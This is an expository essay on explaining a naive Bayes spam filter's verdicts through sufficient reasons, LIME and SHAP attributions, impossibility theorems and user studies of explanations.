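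The connection between sufficient reasons and counterfactuals explains the number 96. Marques-Silva describes contrastive explanations, which are minimal groups of features that could change the verdict if they took other values while the rest stayed fixed. These changes can add words as well as delete them. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise that whole group would be free to change and could reverse the verdict. Here, any six of the 101 absent words form a contrastive explanation, because adding all six would get the message delivered. A sufficient reason can therefore leave out at most five of the absent words, so it must include at least 96.

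A removal set describes one way to reverse the verdict, and that way still works when new words are added to the vocabulary. A sufficient reason has to rule out every way to reverse the verdict, and each new word that favours legitimate mail adds more. Real filters have thousands of such words, so this problem would be much worse with 70,000 features than with 105.

The long list is still useful because it shows how easily adding words can overturn the verdict, which neither the contributions nor the removal sets reveal. A spammer could get this message delivered by adding only six innocent words, perhaps in white letters on a white background.

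### Accepting 95% instead of certainty

One way to shorten the list is to require only that the facts nearly always determine the verdict. Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, study sufficient reasons of this kind for naive Bayes. They fix some of the features and define the explanation's precision as the share of inputs with those feature values that get the same verdict. An explanation with 100% precision is sufficient in the strict sense, but a user could instead ask for, say, 95%.

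Their method starts from an exact sufficient reason found by sorting and tries to drop its facts one at a time, beginning with those that make the least difference. It computes the precision after each removal and restores the fact if the precision is below the required level. In their example, again about radio listeners, the exact reason has three facts. Dropping one of them leaves a precision of 7/8 (87.5%), which is acceptable if the user asked for 85%. Dropping a different one would leave only 6/8 (75%).

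Computing the precision requires counting inputs, and 37 yes-or-no features already give 137 billion of them. To avoid listing them all, Izza and Marques-Silva scale up the weights, round them to whole numbers, and fill in a table one feature at a time. Each entry is the number of combinations of the features so far that keep the total within a given limit, and the program computes it from entries in the previous row. In their example, four features can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the table shows that 50 of the 81 combinations have a sum of at least 8. The work grows with the number of features and the size of the whole numbers, but not with the number of possible inputs.

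On ten standard data sets with 10 to 37 features, the method often shortened explanations considerably. On a data set about mushrooms, the exact reasons averaged 10.7 facts. When Izza and Marques-Silva aimed for at most seven facts and at least 95% precision, the average fell to 5.1 facts, with an average precision of 96.5%. On a data set about chess positions, the average fell from 12.1 facts to 5.5, although more than a third of the explanations still had more than seven. The method took less than two seconds on average in every setting.

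Besides giving up certainty, the shorter list may not be the shortest possible at a given precision, because the method drops facts one at a time. Precision can rise when a fact is dropped, because the remaining facts match a different group of inputs. So even when dropping any single fact would make precision too low, dropping several may leave a smaller list that is precise enough.

The larger problem is that a precision of 95% is a share of all possible combinations of words, most of which nobody would ever write. This is because Izza and Marques-Silva assume that features are independent and that every value is equally likely, which for a mail filter means that each word occurs in half of all messages.

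Under that assumption, asking for 95% precision only shortens the list from 99 facts to 97. About half of the absent words left open would be present in a typical combination, so leaving many of them open would soon reverse the verdict. Precision is 96.9% with seven words open instead of five, and 92.8% with eight.

More realistic frequencies would give a very different result. If each of the 100 new words occurred independently in one message in a hundred, "winner", "free" and "click" alone would keep the verdict the same more than 99% of the time. Izza and Marques-Silva mention an earlier method that does measure precision on the distribution of the data, but it searches heuristically and doesn't offer the same guarantees. Such a percentage also depends on how people write, so it would describe ordinary mail well but not the mail of a spammer who adds six of the missing words on purpose.

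## What do LIME and SHAP add for a model this simple?

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining the output of any classifier. Each produces an attribution, a list that gives every feature a number for its share in one decision. The five-word filter already has such a list, because its contributions add up to the score. That makes it a good test case, since anyone can compare the two methods' attributions with the filter's own contributions.

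### LIME on one message

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It alters the message many times, watches how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard program does this:

1. Choose a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the message, and delete that many words at random. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes. By default, the program makes 5,000 such copies.
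2. Get the classifier's output for each copy, usually the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy an influence that depends on how close it is to the original. If a share t of the distinct words is gone, the influence is exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)). The bandwidth ν sets how fast influence falls as words disappear.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, so that errors on influential copies cost more. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

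The software gives the bandwidth in hundredths, so the default of 25 means ν = 0.25. With this setting, a copy of the example message has an influence of 0.87 if it lacks one of the four words, 0.50 if it lacks two, and 0.14 if it lacks three. For longer messages, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in the explanation by first selecting the most useful words and then fitting coefficients for those alone.

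With a very large number of copies, LIME gives these coefficients for the example message:

| What LIME explains | Bandwidth | free | winner | click | meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of spam | 10 | +0.17 | +0.37 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Probability of spam | 25 (default) | +0.19 | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.15 |
| Probability of spam | very large | +0.23 | +0.40 | +0.18 | −0.23 |
| Log-odds of spam | any | +1.79 | +3.00 | +1.39 | −2.08 |

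At the default setting, "free" looks more important than "meeting", although "meeting" has the larger weight in the filter. At a bandwidth of 10, "meeting" looks like weak evidence of spam, but the filter treats it as strong evidence against spam.

The wrong sign comes from fitting a straight line to a probability that levels off near 1. At a bandwidth of 10, only copies that lack one or two words have much influence on the fit. The average probability is 0.86 for copies that lack one word and 0.69 for copies that lack two, so a word appears to add 0.17 on average. The weight for "meeting" is about 0.15 below that average, which is still slightly above zero.

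Mardaoui and Garreau saw a sign change like this in one of their experiments, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 10 and a positive one above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### What theory says about linear models

The last row of the table follows from two results in the same paper. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is also the sum of its explanations of each model. The filter's score is a weighted sum of such models plus a constant, so LIME returns the weights themselves, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with thousands of copies. LIME uses 5,000 queries to recover four numbers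 that can be read directly from the filter.

Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values instead of ones and zeros. A word's TF-IDF value is its count multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer words. The program then rescales all the values in a message together, so deleting one word changes the values of the others. For a linear model that uses TF-IDF values, Mardaoui and Garreau show that a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 × its weight × its TF-IDF value. They derived the formula for a very large bandwidth, but it also matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a document with 29 distinct words.

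Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same message give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is more than 10^69 at the default bandwidth ν. The evidence that 5,000 copies are enough therefore comes from their experiments, where the runs stayed close to the predicted values.

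For numerical features, such as the number of links in a message, LIME divides each feature's range into boxes, four by default. A coefficient then measures the effect of being in the same box as the original value. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that, for linear models, a close variant of this method returns each true weight times a factor that differs between features and depends on the bandwidth. For a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and doesn't use eight other features, LIME gave about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. When they changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation too, although it mattered as much as x₁. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), confirms that the default version ignores features that a linear model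 doesn't use, but also finds that LIME can give misleading explanations of models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, included more than 90% of those words on average. This is reassuring for models nobody can read, but for the logistic regressions, reading the weights would have identified all of the words.

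Researchers have since proposed many modified versions of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by what they change and which problem they address, such as explanations that change between runs. None of these versions is needed to explain a linear filter if its weights are available.

### Sharing out a total

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else is there. Members join the group one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add, averaged over all possible joining orders.

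For a classifier, the members are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the group S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, with n features in all, is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

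A word's effect on the probability of spam depends on which words were added before it, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders. Averaged over the 24 orders of the four words, starting from a message with none of them, "winner" adds 39.7 percentage points, "free" adds 23.0, "click" adds 17.8, and "meeting" subtracts 22.9. These effects add up to the full rise from 40% to 97.6%.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

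- Local accuracy means that the baseline and the feature values add up to the model's output.
- Missingness means that a feature with no known value gets zero.
- Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every situation, the feature's value doesn't fall.

LIME usually lacks the first of these. At the default bandwidth, its linear model gives the example message a probability of 0.989, while the filter gives 0.976. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's fitting procedure returns exact Shapley values if the copies of the message are given particular influences. A copy that lacks one of the four words then has the same influence as a copy that lacks three. The complete and empty messages have infinite influence, which forces the linear model to match the filter on both.

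### The closed form for a linear score

For a linear score, the order makes no difference. If the model averages over each unknown feature independently, learning the value of one feature changes the average score by the same amount whatever else is known. The Shapley value is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ is the feature's value in this message. The average of a word is the share of all mail that contains it. For "free", that is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

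| Word | Weight | Value in the message | Average value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | +1.79 | 1 | 0.150 | +1.52 |
| winner | +3.00 | 1 | 0.043 | +2.87 |
| click | +1.39 | 1 | 0.132 | +1.20 |
| meeting | −2.08 | 1 | 0.104 | −1.86 |
| invoice | −0.69 | 0 | 0.096 | +0.07 |
| Baseline | | | | −0.11 |
| Total | | | | 3.69 |

The baseline of −0.11 is the average score of all mail. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models prints the model's constant here, which would be −0.41, but then the total would be 3.39. It only comes out right with the average score.)

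SHAP gives "invoice" credit even though the message doesn't contain the word. About one message in ten does, which lowers the average score by 0.07, so this message scores 0.07 higher than it would with an average amount of "invoice". The missingness property doesn't rule this out, because it applies to features whose values are unknown, and the absence of "invoice" is known. LIME gives the word no credit because it only deletes words that are present.

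With a realistic vocabulary, credits like this can add up. Suppose the filter also had the 100 extra words from the discussion of sufficient reasons, each with a weight of −0.69 and each occurring in 1% of mail. If the message contained none of them, each would get a SHAP value of only 0.007, but their total would be 0.69, enough to double the odds. A display of the ten largest values would leave them all out.

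### Compared with what?

SHAP values explain why a message scores higher or lower than a baseline, and whoever sets up the explanation chooses that baseline. Compared with legitimate mail only, the baseline is −0.63, "free" gets +1.70 and "meeting" gets −1.75. Compared with spam, the baseline is +0.68, "free" gets +1.25 and "meeting" gets −2.04. With the spam baseline, "free" adds less to the score because the word is common in spam, and "meeting" counts more strongly against spam because it is less common there than in legitimate mail. Compared with an empty message, the SHAP values are the raw contributions and the baseline is the prior.

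All four lists add up to 3.69, and none is more correct than the others. The recipient of a misfiled message probably wants the comparison with legitimate mail, which shows what sets her message apart from the ones that arrive. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions like this choice of comparison. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies state their assumptions along with their results.

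### Words that always occur together

v(S) can also treat unknown features differently. The calculation above averages over each of them independently. The alternative is to average only over messages that agree with the known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values the second way but often approximate them with independent averaging, so the term "SHAP values" is used for both. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same values only when the features are independent.

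The difference is easy to see with "winner" and "prize", which occur in exactly the same messages. Three equally accurate filters divided a combined weight of 3.00 between them in different ways. Leaving the other words aside, a message with both words gets these SHAP values:

| Weights of "winner" and "prize" | Independent averaging | Averaging given the known words |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 and 0 | +2.87 and 0 | +1.43 and +1.43 |
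| 1.50 and 1.50 | +1.43 and +1.43 | +1.43 and +1.43 |
| 0 and 3.00 | 0 and +2.87 | +1.43 and +1.43 |

In the right-hand column, "prize" gets credit even though the filter gives it a weight of zero. Whenever "prize" is present, "winner" is too, so learning that "prize" is present raises the expected score as much as learning that "winner" is.

Independent averaging is better for finding out what the filter computed. Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature the model never used, such as an applicant's race, which is the mistake Rudin warns about with surrogate models. But independent averaging relies on the filter's behaviour on messages that contain "winner" without "prize", which never occur, and its results depend on how training happened to divide the weight between the two words.

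*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this dilemma. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. Two of the three filters show why. A faithful ranking puts "winner" above "prize" for the filter with weights of 3.00 and 0, and "prize" above "winner" for the filter with weights of 0 and 3.00. A stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be faithful and stable only if it leaves the two words unranked, which makes it incomplete. Reporting one combined value for the pair, as suggested earlier, amounts to giving up completeness. The core of the proof is four lines long, and the paper verifies it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

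### One format for many models

Marques-Silva and colleagues write in a footnote to their work on sufficient reasons that LIME and SHAP can be regarded as "uninteresting" for linear classifiers, because the model is itself linear. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, would probably agree, since they begin their account of it with the sentence "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

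LIME and SHAP are still useful for a simple model because they give the same kind of list for every model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this lets people compare competing classifiers and explain ones that haven't been built yet. Without these tools, an administrator who replaced a naive Bayes filter with a random forest would also have to replace the list of contributions with another kind of explanation, which users would have to learn to read. SHAP also adds a comparison with typical mail and a fair division of the probability, which a linear filter's raw contributions lack.

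However, two lists in the same format can mean different things. LIME at its default setting ranks the words in the example message as "winner", "free", "meeting", "click". SHAP, applied to the score with all mail as the baseline, ranks them as "winner", "meeting", "free", "click". Neither ranking is an error; they differ because LIME approximates the probability near this message, while SHAP divides up the log-odds.

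### When explanations disagree

Disagreements like this are common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

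The interviews also showed what these people count as disagreement. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. Most looked at only the top five to ten features. One interviewee described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

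Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the example message, LIME's top two are "winner" and "free" and SHAP's are "winner" and "meeting", so their feature agreement for k = 2 is one half. They used six such measures to compare six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models, including logistic regression, and found that the methods often disagreed with one another across different kinds of models and data.

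They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. These groups are small, and the interviewees gave their own impressions of how often disagreement occurs. Still, people who choose by habit could rely on the wrong list without noticing.

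*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to change the model instead. It makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may make the model's behaviour easier to summarise, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes little sense, because each follows from its own assumptions. That is clearly right for the five-word filter, where the conflict disappears once a reader knows that one list explains the probability and the other explains the score. With a large model, it is much harder to tell whether two explanations differ because of their assumptions or because one of them approximates the model poorly.

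### What can a reader conclude from the numbers?

People often use attributions to predict how changing the input would change a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

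In a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, a feature's SHAP value doesn't show how the score would change if the feature changed. The SHAP value for the number of links is the height of the links curve at the message's number of links, minus the curve's average height. If a message has ten links, and the curve's height is 2.0 there and 0.5 on average, the SHAP value is +1.5. Suppose the sender wants to know whether removing two links would lower the score. It would if the curve rises between eight and ten links, but it would raise the score if the curve falls there. The SHAP value could be +1.5 in either case, because both curves can have the same height at ten links and the same average.

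Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". They show that for every such pair, a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, includes examples of both behaviours with identical attributions. The model may also be sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

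The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and it assumes features that can take more than a few values. But the sign of a SHAP value can mislead readers even in the five-word filter. "Invoice" has a SHAP value of +0.07, yet adding the word to the message would lower the score by 0.69. For a linear filter, but not for a flexible model, the reader can recover the weight by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Here, 0.07 / (0 − 0.096) is about −0.7.

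The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods also did badly on average, both in theory for randomly chosen polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model about exactly that. For a spam filter, this means deleting the word and looking at the new score, which is how the search for removal sets works.

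The theorem limits what anyone can infer from SHAP values. SHAP does have the two properties in question, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at the same time.

### Large values for irrelevant features

Another objection is that SHAP values can conflict with a strict test of which facts are relevant to the verdict. By this test, a fact is relevant if at least one sufficient reason includes it. The example message has four sufficient reasons. None includes "meeting", because a word that favours legitimate mail can never help to guarantee rejection, so "meeting" is irrelevant. The absence of "invoice" is relevant because two of them include it. Yet SHAP gives "meeting" the second-largest value in magnitude, −1.86, and the absence of "invoice" the smallest, +0.07.

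The mismatch between SHAP and sufficient reasons remains even when both explain the verdict. SHAP explained the score here, but Shapley values can explain the verdict if v(S) is 1 when the filter would reject a message with only the words in S and 0 when it would deliver it. "Winner" then gets 1/2, "free" and "click" get 1/3 each, "meeting" gets −1/6 and the absent "invoice" gets 0. The mismatch arises because the Shapley value also includes the effect of "meeting" in shorter messages, such as one with "free" alone, which the filter rejects but would deliver if "meeting" were added.

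A better defence of SHAP is that the strict test leaves out the strongest evidence against the verdict, which a recipient would want to see when deciding whether to trust it. In the example message, that evidence is "meeting", which divided the odds of spam by eight. Marques-Silva criticises LIME, SHAP and similar methods because they give no guarantee, so the same explanation may be consistent with both an approved loan and a refused one. That criticism is sound when someone reads the top few features as the facts that settled the verdict. "Winner" and "meeting" have the two largest SHAP values for the example message, but they don't settle the verdict, because the filter delivers a message that contains "winner", "meeting" and "invoice".

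## Do such explanations help the people who read them?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it, so researchers test explanations on people. In simulation experiments, people predict the model's output on a new input. In other experiments, they correct the model, edit an input until the model's decision changes, or try to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers also ask people how much they trust the model, which is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The same explanation can help with one of these tasks and not with another.

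### Correcting a mail sorter

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary spam filter. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and uses naive Bayes to sort messages into two folders. When the user selects a message, EluciDebug shows the words that affected its classification, with larger type for words that have a larger ratio between the folders. It also shows a chart of how many messages each folder holds, which is the prior.

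A second panel shows every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add words, remove them, or drag a bar higher to make a word stronger evidence for that folder. Dragging a bar adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the folder's training count, and the predictions change at once.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could teach the classifier only by filing messages in the right folder. The classifier started with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

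The study measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few others there. Each correction by the EluciDebug group raised the score by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% in the other group. After half an hour, the average score was 0.85 in the EluciDebug group and 0.77 in the other.

The five-word filter shows why correcting words can be faster than labelling messages. Suppose it learned from 1,000 legitimate messages and 667 pieces of spam, and it gives the club secretary's raffle announcement odds of 40 to 1 of being spam. Labelling the announcement as legitimate and retraining would lower the odds for an identical message to only 32 to 1, and it would take 47 such labels before the filter delivered one. Removing "winner" and "click" from the filter's vocabulary would lower the odds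 to 1 to 2, so the message would be delivered immediately. But the filter would also deliver a message whose only listed word is "winner", which it now rejects at odds of 13 to 1.

Labelling worked better once the classifier could use more words. During the experiment, it used only the ten most informative words unless a user changed the list. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each person's classifier with all the words in the messages that person had labelled, as text classifiers often do. The group without explanations then scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87, because they had labelled an average of 182 messages each and the EluciDebug group only 47. The claim that explanations made people up to twice as efficient is therefore true per correction, but not over the whole half hour.

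The experiment also tested understanding. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that the software had learned only from these. They then predicted how it would sort twelve other messages and explained why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in graded the explanations. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4.

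Most of the difference came from words that happened to occur in the training messages but had no obvious connection to either sport. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. The two groups did about equally well on obvious words. Most people in both groups got no points for the effect of folder size, although EluciDebug had shown that effect in a chart for every message. Only the EluciDebug group had a list of the classifier's words in front of them during this test. The result shows that people can use such a list to reason about new messages, but not how much they would remember without it.

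### Is it the explanation or the controls?

EluciDebug's users had both explanations and word controls, and the comparison group had neither, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the corrections more efficient. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied the two separately. They ran two online experiments with 180 people each, again with a naive Bayes classifier and messages about hockey and baseball. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Some could correct the classifier's labels, some could name three words it should use, and some could do neither.

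The classifier in the first experiment had learned from 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the participants' corrections afterwards, its accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. Showing participants explanations changed these figures by less than 0.2 points.

This suggests that EluciDebug's advantage came more from the word controls than from the explanations. But the test was limited, since each person saw only 20 messages and the classifier didn't respond to corrections during the test. People also don't need an explanation to know which words relate to hockey. An explanation would probably matter more for a word like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, because nobody would think to remove it without seeing that the classifier relied on it.

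Word controls can also be difficult to use. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which 22 students worked in pairs, talking aloud as they corrected a similar program that sorted office email into five folders. In 40 minutes, each pair filed about 16 messages and ran into 29 difficulties on average. Of these difficulties, 40% involved choosing which word or message to change, and 28% involved working out how changes affected the other predictions. In earlier experiments by the same group, some users' corrections made the predictions worse.

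### Predicting the verdict

Simulation, or predicting a model's outputs, tests understanding more directly, and explanations have a poor record of helping people do it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 examples of a neural network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second version of the test, they saw an input with its output and explanation, and predicted the network's output for an edited copy of that input.

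Hase and Bansal took two precautions to make it harder for students to do well on this test without understanding the network. The students saw no explanations for the inputs whose outputs they had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the output. LIME's explanations, for instance, included the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs the network classified correctly with those it misclassified. Otherwise, a student could have scored well just by recognising a positive film review.

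LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on a table of personal data used to predict income. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points from an average of 62.7%, with a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so it may still have a useful effect on text. The income result could be due to chance. It was the only statistically significant one among ten comparisons of five methods on two kinds of data, and even if no method worked, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

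Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had 30 crowd workers study 40 film reviews with highlighted words and then predict a neural network's verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen LIME's highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for highlights based on attention, the network's internal weighting of words, and 75% for randomly chosen highlights. With about ten people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the real explanations helped.

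Seeing a linear classifier's weights did little to help people predict its decisions in one study, even though the weights describe the classifier exactly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a logistic regression that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People who saw its weights during practice predicted 54.5% of its decisions correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. Neither group did much better than chance, although everyone had been able to edit the practice reviews and watch the classifier's confidence change.

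Seeing a model's weights can help people predict its output if the model has very few of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants saw New York apartments and estimated the price that a linear model would predict. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, which were the same in every version.

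People who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its output best. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, those who saw all eight features with their weights did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's point that a model can be fully open to inspection and still too large to simulate. The participants could see the weights while they made their predictions, whereas in the hotel experiment the weights were no longer shown by then, and the classifier used far more than two words.

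Some newer methods do better when people can consult the explanation during the test. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants without explanations correctly predicted how a model would classify news stories 70.8% of the time. Participants did significantly better with explanations that described the text using broader concepts. Such a test shows that the explanations are readable, but part of the gain may come from explanations that reveal the answer. The test is also further from ordinary use, since the recipient of a blocked message already knows it was blocked.

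### Changing the verdict

Arora and colleagues gave the same participants a second task. After guessing the classifier's verdict on a review, they had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier would change its verdict, or at least become less confident. They couldn't change what the review said about the stay, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't invent an unfriendly member of staff.

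The 173 participants were split into seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and ten test reviews, with a test review after every two practice ones. Explanations appeared only during practice. Arora and colleagues chose hotel reviews because people identify fake ones only about 60% of the time, so participants had few correct ideas of their own. The logistic regression was 87.8% accurate, and the other classifier, Google's neural network BERT, was 89.8% accurate.

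| Classifier and explanation | Verdicts guessed | Verdicts changed in practice | Verdicts changed in the test | Confidence lowered in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
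| BERT, weights of a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, surrogate's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

People who could see the linear classifier's weights changed its verdict more than four times as often as people who could not. After the weights were removed, the advantage almost disappeared, with the first group changing the verdict 16.0% of the time and the second 15.0%. The first group still lowered the classifier's confidence somewhat more, by an estimated 2.9 points, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes no effect, and Arora and colleagues call it significant at the 5% level in their text but only at the 10% level in their table.

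What people learned from the weights probably did not carry over because the highlights in each practice review covered only the words in that review, and the next review contained different ones. Martens and Provost's removal sets also varied from page to page.

For BERT, LIME did not help people during practice or in the test. Integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to each word, helped only while people could see the highlights. The most helpful explanation came from a linear surrogate that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The surrogate matched BERT's verdict on 88.2% of them. Participants saw words highlighted according to the surrogate's weights, along with its 20 strongest words for each class. In the test, where they had none of this help, they lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with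 9.2 for people who had seen no explanation.

Much of the difference came from the cue words. Without them, the surrogate's weights led to a reduction of 14.9 points, which was not clearly better than no explanation. Unlike highlights, a list of 40 words applies to every review and suggests words to add as well as delete. In the test, 18.2% of the words people inserted came from the list. The group with the linear classifier didn't get such a list, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped them.

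The surrogate's success is consistent with Rudin's warning that a surrogate can misdescribe what the original model computed. To lower BERT's confidence, people needed words that usually pushed its output in a known direction, and the surrogate could supply them even if it used them quite differently from BERT. The experiment is also a reminder that senders can learn from the reasons shown to recipients.

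### Why editing is easier than predicting

Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and verdicts without understanding how all the words combine. These associations are enough for editing, but simulation also requires knowing how the words combine.

Suppose a reader remembers that the five-word filter treats "free", "winner" and "click" as signs of spam and "meeting" and "invoice" as signs of legitimate mail, but has forgotten the weights. She expects the filter to reject a message only if it contains more spam words than legitimate ones. She is wrong about six of the 32 possible messages. All six contain equal numbers of spam and legitimate words, so the verdict depends on the sizes of the weights and on the prior. For example, she expects the filter to deliver a message with "winner" and "meeting", but the filter rejects it.

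The same reader can lower the score of every rejected message by deleting a spam word or adding a legitimate one. If one edit isn't enough, she can make another. She doesn't have to calculate the score herself, because the filter does that and shows her the result.

Correcting a classifier takes less knowledge than simulating it. A user who notices "Posting" in a list of words can remove it without knowing its weight or what the other words contribute, and the program then recalculates every prediction. The user needs to find only one mistake, while a person simulating the classifier needs to know nearly everything that matters for a given message. This difference grows when the classifier uses thousands of words.

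The scoring also makes a benefit easier to detect when people edit messages than when they guess the classifier's verdict. A guess is either right or wrong, so someone who understands the classifier slightly better may score no higher than someone who doesn't understand it at all. Edits are scored by how far they lower the classifier's confidence, which can show small improvements. But this score can also make an effect look more useful than it is. A sender who lowers the filter's confidence that a message is spam from 97% to 90% gains nothing if the filter still rejects it.

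### Noticing mistakes

Reading an explanation does not always make people better at spotting a wrong verdict. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended each session with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model's price predictions for these were much too high. After seeing each prediction, participants estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes less than those who couldn't.

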